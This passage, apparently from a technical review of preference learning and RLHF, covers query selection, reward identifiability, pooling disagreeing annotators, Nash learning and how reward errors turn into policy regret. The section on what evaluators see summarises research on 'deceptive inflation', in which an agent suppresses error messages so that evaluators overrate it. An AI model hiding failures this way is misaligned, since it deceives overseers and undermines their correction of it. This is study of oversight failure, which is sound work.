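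The same gap appears in experiments. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) used simulated users to test a query method based on information gain in two navigation tasks. The method reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% and 97% compared with the best rival, but raised policy accuracy by only 5 and 1 percentage points. In the second task, accuracy started at around 90%, so there was little to gain. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used 60 comparisons in each of 12 simulated control tasks. Of the three selection rules, only mutual information did at least as well as random choice with all five methods for estimating uncertainty. Yet policies trained on the five resulting rewards performed about equally well.

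### Designs for estimating the reward

Classical experimental design starts from Fisher information, which measures how strongly a label's probability responds to the quantity being estimated. If the reward is linear in known features of a response, then, as Liu and colleagues set out, one comparison contributes

σ(u) · (1 − σ(u)) · Δφ Δφᵀ

where u is the difference in reward and Δφ is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. The scalar factor is largest, at 0.25, when the responses are equally good, and it shrinks towards zero when the outcome is nearly certain. Adding these matrices over all comparisons gives the total information, whose inverse approximates the covariance of the estimates. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the total, which gives the confidence region the smallest possible volume.

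Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the developer starts with no knowledge of them. The D-optimal design then assigns 47% of the labels to comparing A with B, 47% to A with C, and 6% to B with C. Calculating these shares requires the true rewards, which the labels are meant to estimate, so in practice developers use their current estimates and revise the design as labels arrive.

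Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that such designs waste labels on settled questions. A wide confidence interval for a reward difference does no harm to the ranking if the whole interval lies above zero, whereas a narrow one that includes zero leaves the ranking open. Their greedy rule therefore queries the pair with the largest value of

(half-width of the interval) − |estimated difference|.

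They give an example with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small difference ε and the rest have a difference of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that uses only width needs d/ε² labels to rank every pair, while the greedy rule needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these come to 10,000 and 200 labels.

Their main guarantee is for a second, more elaborate algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, it ranks every pair in the pool correctly. The leading term in the number of labels is

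ρ⋆ = min over designs of max over pairs of (variance of the estimated difference) / (true difference)²

and there are further terms that grow roughly with the square of the number of features. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method that is reliable on all such problems. It matches the leading term up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the largest reward difference: about 2.8 if no difference exceeds 3, and 19 if the limit is 5. The guarantee assumes a correct choice model, rewards that are linear in known features, and no exact ties. It also requires people to label all the selected pairs again at the end, because the confidence bound does not hold for data that the algorithm chose adaptively.

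The theory explains which problems are hard, but its constants are far too large for planning how many labels to collect. For Zhao and Jun's synthetic test, with 100 pairs and 15 features, the formula for the warm-up stage requires more than four million labels at 95% confidence. The version they ran used 75.

The experiments used Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen two-billion-parameter model. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five baselines: random choice, uncertainty sampling (which picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference), selective sampling, a rule based on interval width, and D-optimal design. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. When the reward models were used to pick the best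 of eight responses, the greedy rule again did best on average, though some of the confidence intervals for its advantage included zero.

Ranking every pair correctly is still the wrong target for a penalised policy. Near-ties take the most labels to settle, and misranking them does the least harm. The policy also depends on the size of each reward difference. A learned reward of 1 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C ranks them correctly, but the optimal policy for that reward has a regret of 0.238, worse than the untrained reference policy's 0.135. Zhao and Jun leave the effect on the aligned model as an open question.

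### Designs aimed at the final policy

*OPRIDE* (2026) argues that queries chosen to reduce uncertainty about the reward can refine it in regions that the best policy never visits, so its method seeks information about the optimal policy instead. Han and colleagues go further and judge a design by the expected J of the policy trained on its labels.

When the reward errors are small, regret is approximately Var(r̂ − r)/(2β), with the variance taken over responses drawn from the best policy π⋆. An error on a response that π⋆ almost never produces therefore adds almost nothing to regret. Averaging over possible labels gives the trace of the inverse information matrix multiplied by a matrix that weights each direction by its importance to the policy. Han and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on regret, governed by a criterion of this form. Their proof covers direct preference optimisation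 (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, and assumes that the family of policies includes the optimal one.

In the example with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, minimising the approximate regret gives roughly 87% of the labels to A and B, compared with 47% under the D-optimal design. It needs about 36% fewer labels than the D-optimal design to reach the same expected regret. Han and colleagues found that their designs used labels more efficiently than common selection rules in synthetic problems and when training language models on film reviews and Anthropic's comparisons.

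However, because the approximation computes the design at a single best guess, it treats C as worth about 0 and collects few comparisons involving C. It therefore ignores the 10% chance that C is worth 5, which was the only reason to ask about C. Averaging over the full posterior can take that chance into account.

### Exploration bonuses

When people label responses during training, the developer can also influence which responses the model produces. An exploration bonus does this by rewarding the model for responses whose quality is still uncertain. This follows the principle of optimism, which means treating an uncertain response as if it might turn out well and using the labels to correct the estimate if it doesn't.

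Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on the comparisons collected so far. Let ψ be the difference between two responses' features. After each label they update a matrix V = λI + Σψψᵀ, and they set the bonus for a new pair to

b = w · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where w is a scale factor. With λ = 1 and a ψ of length 1, the square root is 1 for a direction that nobody has compared and 0.1 after 99 comparisons along it. Training then maximises the usual DPO objective plus a multiple of the average of σ(estimated reward difference + b).

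The guarantee assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, that rewards are linear in d known features, and that a finite list of candidate rewards includes the true one. It bounds the total shortfall over T rounds in how often the policy's responses win, relative to those of an optimal policy. Ignoring logarithms, the part of this shortfall due to exploration grows no faster than d√T times a factor exponential in the scale of the rewards, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

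Zhang and colleagues present a second bound as an improvement for tasks with diverse data, but it can improve on their first only in constants and logarithmic factors. Its main exploration term is √(dT/γ) if every direction in feature space receives an expected coverage of at least γ per round. They also assume that ψ has length at most 1, so the coverage across d directions adds up to at most 1. This means that γ cannot exceed 1/d, and √(dT/γ) is never smaller than d√T.

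The experiments are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model for three rounds, using labels from a reward model. On prompts similar to the training prompts, its final win rate was 74.1%, against 72.5% for DPO without a bonus. Two earlier bonus methods reached 72.9% (XPO) and 73.2% (POPO). In a coding test where preferences came from running the programs, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved 62.5% of the easy problems, against 57.6% with plain DPO. All methods ran for the same number of rounds, so these figures show better results from equal labelling and do not measure how many labels a bonus would save.

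### Choosing who answers

People differ in how closely their choices follow the reward. Liu and colleagues describe models that give annotator j a sensitivity s, so that the probability of preferring y to y′ is σ(su), where u = r(y) − r(y′) is the reward difference. The Fisher information about u is then s² · σ(su) · (1 − σ(su)).

A more sensitive annotator gives more information when two responses are close in value, but less when they are far apart. If the responses differ by 1, a label from an annotator with s = 2 carries 0.42 units of information, compared with 0.20 for s = 1. If they differ by 3, it carries 0.010, compared with 0.045, because the sensitive annotator picks the better response almost every time and we learn little from the label about the size of the gap. Some methods therefore choose the comparison and the annotator together. The sensitive annotator is much better for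 deciding whether C is worth 5 or 0, since the value of one comparison of C with B is 0.030 with that annotator and 0.006 with the other.

In the model, all annotators share the same reward and differ only in consistency. Someone with different values would look unreliable, so a rule that favours reliable annotators would select that person less often. The reduction in labels would then come from narrowing the group whose preferences count.

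### How selection goes wrong

Most selection rules are myopic, meaning that they value each question as if it were the last. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for example, values a question as if it will act immediately after the answer. Suppose each comparison costs 0.01. One comparison of C with B is worth only 0.006, so a myopic developer stops. Two comparisons together are worth 0.029, well above their cost of 0.02, because one win for C hardly changes the policy but a second raises C's probability to more than a quarter. The developer can do better still by asking again only if C wins the first time, which keeps almost all of the value and takes 1.2 comparisons on average.

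Boutilier's recursive formula handles such sequences exactly, but solving it is impractical for large problems. *Preference Construction* (2025) plans several questions ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of answers and explores the promising ones further. This avoids the short-sightedness of choosing one question at a time, but the search aims to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences and doesn't account for how the answers would change the final decision.

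A harder problem is knowing where the learned reward is uncertain. A common approach is to train several reward models and measure how much their predictions differ. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and none was best throughout. Model size and starting point mattered most, and starting from a model already trained to predict rewards helped. The gains from size diminished, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. Comparisons also don't determine the absolute level of reward, so reward models can rank every pair the same way but assign different levels. Unless training centres their outputs, these differences inflate the uncertainty estimate.

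Overconfidence is especially damaging when a reward model is used to choose questions. If the model assigned a 0.1% chance, instead of 10%, that C has a reward of 5, the apparent value of learning C's reward would fall from 0.048 to 0.0005, too little to justify asking about it. *RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better queries or policies. Zhou and Biyik, whose method tracks uncertainty in only 200 dimensions of a small network, doubt whether it will work for very large reward models.

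Selection also makes a wrong choice model more harmful. If the model is right, choosing questions based on earlier answers does not bias an exact posterior. But if people answer at random 10% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the model ignores this, the size of the error depends on which pairs are compared. When the true difference between A and C is 1, unlimited labels on A and C would give an estimate of 0.885, as before, while unlimited labels on A and B and on B and C would give about 0.79.

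*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits the prediction error of regression models into the part that no model in the chosen family could avoid, the part due to limited data, and an interaction between the two. The interaction can be negative, which means the selected data shift the estimate in the opposite direction to the model's built-in error. Standard information gain doesn't account for this interaction or for whether the selected cases resemble those the model will later be used on. In the paper's experiments, a selection rule that included both did better than one based on information alone.

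### Whether random pairs do as well

In the running example, random sampling would be a poor way to choose comparisons. Two different responses drawn from the reference policy are A and B 92% of the time and B and C only 3% of the time. The average randomly sampled comparison is worth about 0.0003, one twentieth as much as a comparison of B with C.

Experiments with language models gave different results. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection while training models of up to seven billion parameters on responses from the current policy, labelled by AI judges. Active selection did not meaningfully improve win rate over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did prevent a loss of benchmark accuracy in one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When that model was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, which lowered its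 accuracy by about 10 points on average.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule. It picks the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the *largest* estimated difference in reward, whose labels are the easiest to predict. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is close to the opposite of selecting pairs by Fisher information, so the result is evidence against that rule more than against selection in general. Even so, random pairs from the current policy are a strong baseline, because they already concentrate on responses the policy is likely to give. Zhang and colleagues raised the final average reward from −2.63 to 0.21 by drawing both responses from the current policy, instead of one from the previous policy and one from the reference policy. Adding their bonus to plain DPO made a smaller difference on general-assistant prompts, from −0.02 to 0.66.

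The example favours selection because the developer knows that C might be excellent. For a large model, nobody has a list of rare responses that might be worth 5, and the uncertainty estimates that could produce such a list are unreliable. When AI labels cost less than a cent each, labelling more random pairs is usually more sensible than using computing time to select pairs.

The case for selection is stronger when labels are expensive and the reward has few parameters. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asked people to compare outcomes of transplant allocation and fitted a linear utility function to their answers. About 40 well-chosen comparisons were enough for an accurate fit, and the selection algorithm substantially reduced the number of questions needed. An allocation policy trained on the fitted utility achieved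 95% of the best utility possible with hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. Most of that improvement presumably comes from optimising for people's stated values, which could also have been done with a larger number of randomly chosen questions.

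## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about a reward

Collecting more comparisons, or choosing them better, reduces the error that comes from having few labels. Two other problems can remain even with unlimited labels. The reward may not be identifiable, meaning that different rewards predict exactly the same labels, so we cannot tell from the data which one is right. The model may also be misspecified, meaning that people choose in a way that no reward in the model can reproduce. The best-fitting reward can then be wrong even if it is unique.

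### Reward differences and their scale

Even unlimited comparisons determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. The rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + f(x) fit the comparisons equally well, where f is any function of the prompt alone. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward becomes unique once the reward of one response is known.

This ambiguity does not affect how policies compare under J. Adding f(x) to the reward raises J by the average of f(x) for every policy, so the gaps between policies and the regret stay the same. In the formula for the best policy, the shift multiplies each response's weight and the sum Z by the same factor, exp(f(x)/β), which cancels.

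The argument needs a chain of comparisons that links all the responses to a prompt. If people compared only A with B, C's reward could be anything. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes a similar point about whole domains, where learned rewards are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. So a developer who discards every response with a learned reward below zero, whatever the prompt, is relying on reward levels that the labels don't determine.

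The scale of the reward causes more trouble. Suppose people prefer y to y′ with probability σ(s · (r(y) − r(y′))), where s measures how consistently they choose, and that s is ½ although the developer assumes 1. Labels now favour B over A 62% of the time instead of 73%, and the developer learns rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, half the true values. Policy optimisation then maximises

E[ s · r ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = s · ( E[ r ] − (β/s) · KL(π ‖ π₀) ).

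The constant s in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so a wrong assumption about noise has exactly the same effect as changing β. Here β doubles, so B's share under the trained policy falls from 63% to 51%. Regret is 0.033, about a quarter of the 0.135 that training could gain. If people were twice as consistent as assumed, the effective β would be 0.5 and the policy would give B 82%.

Comparisons cannot reveal s separately from the scale of the reward. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) shows that multiplying the reward weights and the noise temperature (1/s here) by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. It removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to add up to 1. This convention fixes the unit of reward, but a developer still has to decide how much reward a unit of KL divergence is worth.

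Developers who adjust β until the results look right can correct an overall error in s without estimating it, but a single β cannot correct an s that varies between prompts. If s is ½ for legal questions and 2 for cooking questions, the policy behaves as if the penalty were four times as large for law as for cooking, only because people judge the two with different consistency.

### Which ambiguities matter for which use

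Skalse and co-authors treat any source of data as a function of the true reward. Two rewards are indistinguishable if the function gives the same output for both. A later use of the reward, such as finding the best policy, is also a function of it, and the data are good enough for that use if indistinguishable rewards always lead to the same result. So a reward can be ambiguous in infinitely many ways and still be perfectly adequate. For a single prompt or a set of prompts, with all responses compared, this gives:

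| Labels | What they leave open | Enough for the best response? | Enough for the best penalised policy? | Enough to compare rewards across prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, with known s | A shift for each prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy, with unknown s | The shifts and the scale | Yes | No | No |
| Noiseless | Everything except the order | Yes | No | No |

Noiseless labels do worse because only people's errors show how large a difference in reward is. Without errors, rewards of 1, 2 and 0 would produce the same labels as rewards of 1, 4 and 0.

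Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which the order of outcomes is not enough to determine the better action, even without a penalty. A safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal probability. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, but the safe action is better if the win is worth 9. In both cases, noiseless comparisons of the outcomes rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last.

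Tasks with several steps add another ambiguity, since a total reward of 2 could come from 1 and 1 or from 0 and 2. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and co-authors that, if all paths have the same fixed length, noisy comparisons of whole paths determine each path's total reward up to one constant. That is enough to find the optimal policy without knowing how the total splits across steps. Knox and colleagues point out that when people compare equally long excerpts of tasks that can end early, adding a constant to the reward of every step changes no label but can reverse the goal. For example, changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 changes the best policy from finishing quickly to avoiding finishing.

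### Pooling people who disagree

So far we have assumed that everyone shares one reward. In practice, developers pool labels from many people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes reward learning as fitting a single number per response to the choice probabilities of a whole population. Even if each person is perfectly consistent, there may be no set of numbers that fits those probabilities.

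Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, and each always follows their ranking. Two thirds of the pooled labels favour A over B, two thirds favour B over C, and two thirds favour C over A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an exact test of whether a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce such choice probabilities. It can only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons, because the reward differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero. Here each log odds is log 2, so they add up to about 2.08 instead of zero. With equally many labels on each pair, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

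Whether that is a mistake depends on how much each person cares. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, each response has a mean reward of 1 and equal fitted rewards are correct. If the first person's values are ten times as large, the means are 7 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C, but the labels do not change.

Xing also applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The cyclic part of the votes was larger than sampling noise could explain, so no single score per model fits them. Xing's theory attributes such cycles to uneven attention, discussed below, but users with different tastes would produce them too. Even one person's choices can form a cycle if different qualities decide different comparisons.

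With only two responses there is no cycle to check, since some reward difference fits any percentage. Suppose 60% of people favour response D over response E by 2, while 40% favour E by 4. The pooled share of labels for D is

0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · σ(−4) = 0.528 + 0.007 = 0.536

and the learned difference is log(0.536/0.464) ≈ +0.14. The mean difference is 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 4 = −0.4. If the reference policy gives each response 50% and β is 1, the best policy for the mean reward gives D 40%, but the trained policy gives it 54%. Its regret is 0.037, nearly twice the 0.020 of the untrained policy.

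The sign is wrong because the logistic function flattens out. A person can contribute at most one vote per label, however strongly they feel. If the minority opposed D by 10 instead of 4, the learned difference would fall only to +0.11, while the mean would fall to −2.8. When everyone's differences are small, the curve is almost straight and pooling works well. Dividing all the original differences by ten gives a learned value of −0.038 and a mean of −0.040.

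*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that if developers sample all pairs equally often, a reward learned from pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another response. In the paper's example, an assistant advises students on college admissions. Most customers come from wealthier families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant. Because pooling is in effect a voting rule, people can also have a reason to misreport their preferences to sway the result.

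Training on pooled preferences can also produce a compromise that nobody likes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulated one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee. The model trained on their pooled choices produced lukewarm coffee. In a test with language models, one simulated annotator liked short sentences and the other long ones, and the trained model often wrote sentences of medium length.

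The mean reward is not a neutral standard either, because labels measure how consistently people choose, not how much the outcome matters to them. If the 40% who oppose D simply read more carefully, their figure of 4 overstates how much they have at stake. The scale ambiguity applies here too, with a separate unknown scale for each person.

### How much pooling can cost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get. They assume that utilities are comparable, that each person's utility for a response lies between 0 and 1, and that everyone chooses with the same consistency s. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, in the worst case over all populations. If each person gives one comparison, then even with unlimited people no method can guarantee a distortion below

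(s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

when there are many possible responses. This is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.53 for s = 5, and it approaches s/2 as s grows.

The proof uses a population whose labels give no information about which response is best. Suppose s = 5 and 4.8% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 95.2% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.02. Each response then has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, because a few strong preferences exactly balance many weak ones. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.048, about 2.5 times the 0.019 of any other.

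Standard RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable loss. Without a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the expression above. With such a limit, it can grow exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces. No single reward fits all the pairs, so maximum likelihood fits the frequent comparisons well and the rare ones poorly. The policy has to stay near the reference, so it must choose between the two responses whose comparison was fitted poorly. It remains open whether RLHF can fail this badly when the pairs come from the reference policy itself, which is closer to normal practice.

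### What evaluators notice and see

People who agree about everything can still produce misleading labels. Xing distinguishes comparisons where the responses are close in value from those where the difference is hard to notice, as when one answer contains a subtle error. In both cases the labels split close to 50/50, so the Bradley-Terry model treats both as small differences in reward. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the true difference and the attention the pair receives. If attention is the same for every pair, it only changes the scale of the differences.

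If people judge some pairs less attentively than others, the fitted reward can rank the answers wrongly. Suppose B is a technical answer, so that comparisons involving B reflect only a fifth of the true difference in reward, while people judge A against C with full attention. B then beats A 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, and A beats C 73% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but with equally many labels on each pair, the fitted rewards are 0.71 for A, 0.66 for B and 0 for C, which wrongly puts A first. The resulting policy has a regret of 0.135, so training has brought no improvement.

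Developers could catch this error by looking at the pair A and B alone, but with a fifth of the attention, reliably detecting a difference takes about 25 times as many labels. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot in general separate reward, attention and default tendencies, whatever model the developer fits. Other measurements may help, such as response times, which in a dataset of visual judgements gave information that single labels lacked about the size of the difference. Giving evaluators more time or expert help addresses the problem more directly.

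Even attentive evaluators can misjudge behaviour when they see only part of what happened. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install a second program. The evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. We can value stopping after the drivers at 0, a visible failure of the second step at −5 and a hidden failure at −6, since nobody can fix a failure they don't know about. If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped or hidden a failure. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values the log at −3, and so prefers the hidden failure to the visible one with probability σ(2) = 88%. The evaluator becomes more likely to prefer the visible failure only when they are more than 83% sure that such a log hides a failure.

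Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy makes evaluators overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy. They also describe the opposite fault, overjustification, where the policy gives up real value to look good, for example by printing long logs the user does not want in order to prove that it succeeded. They prove that if what happened fully determines the log, any policy that RLHF produces with unlimited labels and that is not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults relative to the best policy.

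A developer who knew the evaluator's beliefs could only partly correct for them, because the labels reveal the average value of the outcomes that the evaluator considers possible. In the example this average is −3, which fits values of 0 and −6 but also −3 and −3. If the same events occur in other logs, the labels on those logs may determine the individual values. Lang and colleagues show that when they do, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Otherwise, the rewards that fit the labels can include some whose optimal policies have arbitrarily high regret.

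### Judging decisions, and changing one's mind

The standard model for tasks with several steps assumes that people compare the rewards collected in two excerpts. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how good the decisions were. Imagine one excerpt in which a car speeds towards a wall but has not yet hit it, and another in which a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second contains any damage, yet most people would presumably prefer it. The proposed model says that people prefer the excerpt with less regret, by which Knox and colleagues mean how far its actions fall short of optimal ones, added up over the excerpt. (This is a property of behaviour in an excerpt, whereas regret elsewhere here is a property of a trained policy.)

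Knox and colleagues tested both models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the standard one, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Policies trained with the regret model also reached near-optimal performance more often with few labels, though both models did well with enough labels. They also prove that unlimited labels from people who follow the regret model determine the set of optimal policies, even if the labels contain no noise.

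The regret model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is least plausible for tasks where they lack expertise. Computing regret during training also requires estimating how well an optimal policy would do under each candidate reward. The regret model and the standard model coincide for a language model that writes one response and stops, but they differ in long conversations and agent tasks. If people prefer an excerpt in which the model asks a useful question, the standard model assigns reward to the question itself. A policy that can collect this reward repeatedly can then increase its total reward by continuing to ask.

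People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who watches someone choose repeatedly and learn from the results. If we know only that the person's average shortfall per choice shrinks to zero, the observer can do almost as well as the person by predicting that their latest choice is the best one, but no method can reliably recover the rewards of all the options. Someone who soon settles on a favourite gives little evidence of how much worse the other options are, and we need those differences to optimise a penalised policy. The observer can recover the rewards if the person keeps choosing with a known level of noise and the person's estimates converge to the true rewards.

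In comparison data, labellers' early confusion affects the estimated reward difference less and less if the same people keep labelling. Suppose the first 100 labels on A and B are random and later ones follow the true reward difference of 1. The expected share of labels preferring B then implies a difference of about 0.72 after 400 labels and 0.99 after 10,000. But if developers keep replacing their labellers, and a quarter of all labels come from people who are still guessing, the estimate stays at about 0.72 however many labels they collect.

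### Richer choice models and separate annotators

One way to address misspecification is to use a more flexible choice model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own normal distribution of utility, so a response that divides people can have both a high mean and a wide spread. This flexibility creates a new ambiguity, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper resolves this with two anchors, which are extra labels that show how often a response's utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. For example, if the utility exceeds 1 half the time and 0 about 84% of the time, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1. Developers therefore have to collect absolute judgements, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

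Siththaranjan and colleagues also learn a distribution of scores for each response. They trained on Anthropic's public comparisons without telling the model whether people had judged each one for helpfulness or harmlessness. The method detected the conflict between the two aims. Penalising responses with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). This form of risk aversion reduces bad outcomes but no longer maximises average reward.

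Another reply is to model each annotator. *PEBS* (2026) considers people who rate responses from 0 to 100, some of whom use the whole scale and some only a small part of it. Pooling their ratings mixes these habits with real differences in quality. *PEBS* instead uses partial pooling, which places each person's estimate between that person's own data and the group average. The more data a person provides, the closer the estimate is to that person's own data. This method requires developers to record who gave each label and to collect several labels from each person.

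Anonymous comparisons cannot replace those records. Suppose half of a population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. Linking several comparisons to the same person would also distinguish these two populations, because in the first, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. Dumoulin and colleagues separated their two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice, but the same approach failed on their language models. Even once developers know each person's reward, they must still either decide how to weigh one person against another or give different people different policies.

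### Replacing the reward by a game

Nash learning from human feedback drops the single reward altogether. It estimates P(y ≻ y′), the share of people who prefer y to y′, for each pair of responses, and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival:

max over π of min over π′ of E[ P(y ≻ y′) ]

where y comes from π and y′ from π′. This is a two-player game, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. A developer can keep both policies close to the reference with a limit or a penalty on the KL divergence.

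Without such a limit, the solution for the cycle of A, B and C gives each response a probability of one third. No other policy wins more than half of its comparisons against this one. Under a single reward, all policies in this cycle score equally, even one that always answers A and loses to C in two thirds of comparisons.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible distortion for any population, any limit on the KL divergence and any sampling method that covers every pair. Their proof starts from the fact that the Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. They then bound the logistic curve above and below with straight lines to convert this win rate into a bound on the ratio of the two policies' average utilities.

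Nash learning does not recover how strongly people feel. D wins 53.6% of comparisons with E, so without a KL limit Nash learning always answers D, even though E has the higher average utility (0.40 versus 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, with s = 4). The ratio of 1.33 is within the guarantee, which allows up to 2.07, but the policy is the one RLHF would choose.

Nash learning also has to estimate more quantities. For 1,000 responses to a prompt, a reward has 999 free differences, while a general table of preferences has 499,500 entries. A network can generalise across pairs, but the result still doesn't measure how good a response is on its own. The method also drops the objective J, so a developer can no longer summarise the uncertainty with one mean reward per response.

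These guarantees all apply to the population as a whole, and a policy with a high average can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to policies that depend on a user's groups. The groups may overlap, but developers must choose them in advance and know each user's membership. With enough data, the method achieves the bound of Gölz and colleagues in every group at once, and its distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give every time. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

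The error bound for a group depends on the number of comparisons from its members, so getting the same bound for a group with 1% of users takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as for the whole population. The guarantee is also very conservative. For four responses, ten groups, 95% confidence and no KL limit, the formula requires about 230,000 comparisons from a group to ensure that no fixed rival policy beats the trained one in that group by more than 55% to 45%.

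## How errors in the learned reward become losses for the policy

Every learned reward is wrong on some responses. Policy optimisation multiplies each response's probability by exp(reward/β), so an error that is harmless on one response can cause a large loss on another.

### From reward error to regret

Recall that the regret of any policy π is β · KL(π ‖ π⋆), where π⋆ is the best policy for the true reward. Now let π̂ be the exact best policy for the learned reward r̂, and let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the error on response y. Each response's weight is π₀ exp(r/β) · exp(e/β), and therefore

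π̂(y) = π⋆(y) exp(e(y)/β) / E⋆[ exp(e/β) ]

where E⋆ is an average over responses from π⋆. So errors reweight the best policy exactly as rewards reweight the reference policy. Taking the logarithm of π̂/π⋆ and averaging over responses from π̂ gives

Regret(π̂) = E[ e under π̂ ] − β log E⋆[ exp(e/β) ].

If the error is the same on every response, the two terms cancel.

Suppose the learned rewards of A and B are correct, at 1 and 2, but C's learned reward is 5 when its true reward is 0. With β = 1, this error raises C's weight from 0.02 to 0.02 · e⁵ = 2.968, which is more than B's 2.808. The trained policy then chooses C 40% of the time. Its mean true reward is 0.98, below the reference policy's 1.36, and its regret is about 1.50, eleven times the reference policy's.

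| Learned reward of C | Probability of C | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.00003 | 0.004 |
| 0 (correct) | 0.004 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.197 | 0.574 |
| 5 | 0.401 | 1.496 |

Overrating C by 5 causes about 350 times as much regret as underrating it by 5, because the best policy hardly ever answers C and so loses almost nothing by dropping it. The small-error approximation Var(r̂ − r)/(2β) predicts a regret of only 0.056 for the overrating, because it does not account for the error itself making C common.

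### Why accuracy is a poor guide

This faulty reward correctly ranks 92% of pairs of distinct responses drawn from the reference policy, because 92% of those pairs are A and B. Developers see only how often the reward model predicts held-out labels, not how often it ranks pairs correctly, and even the true reward would miss some labels because people label inconsistently. The true reward would predict 73.6% of the labels on such pairs, and the faulty one predicts 69.0%.

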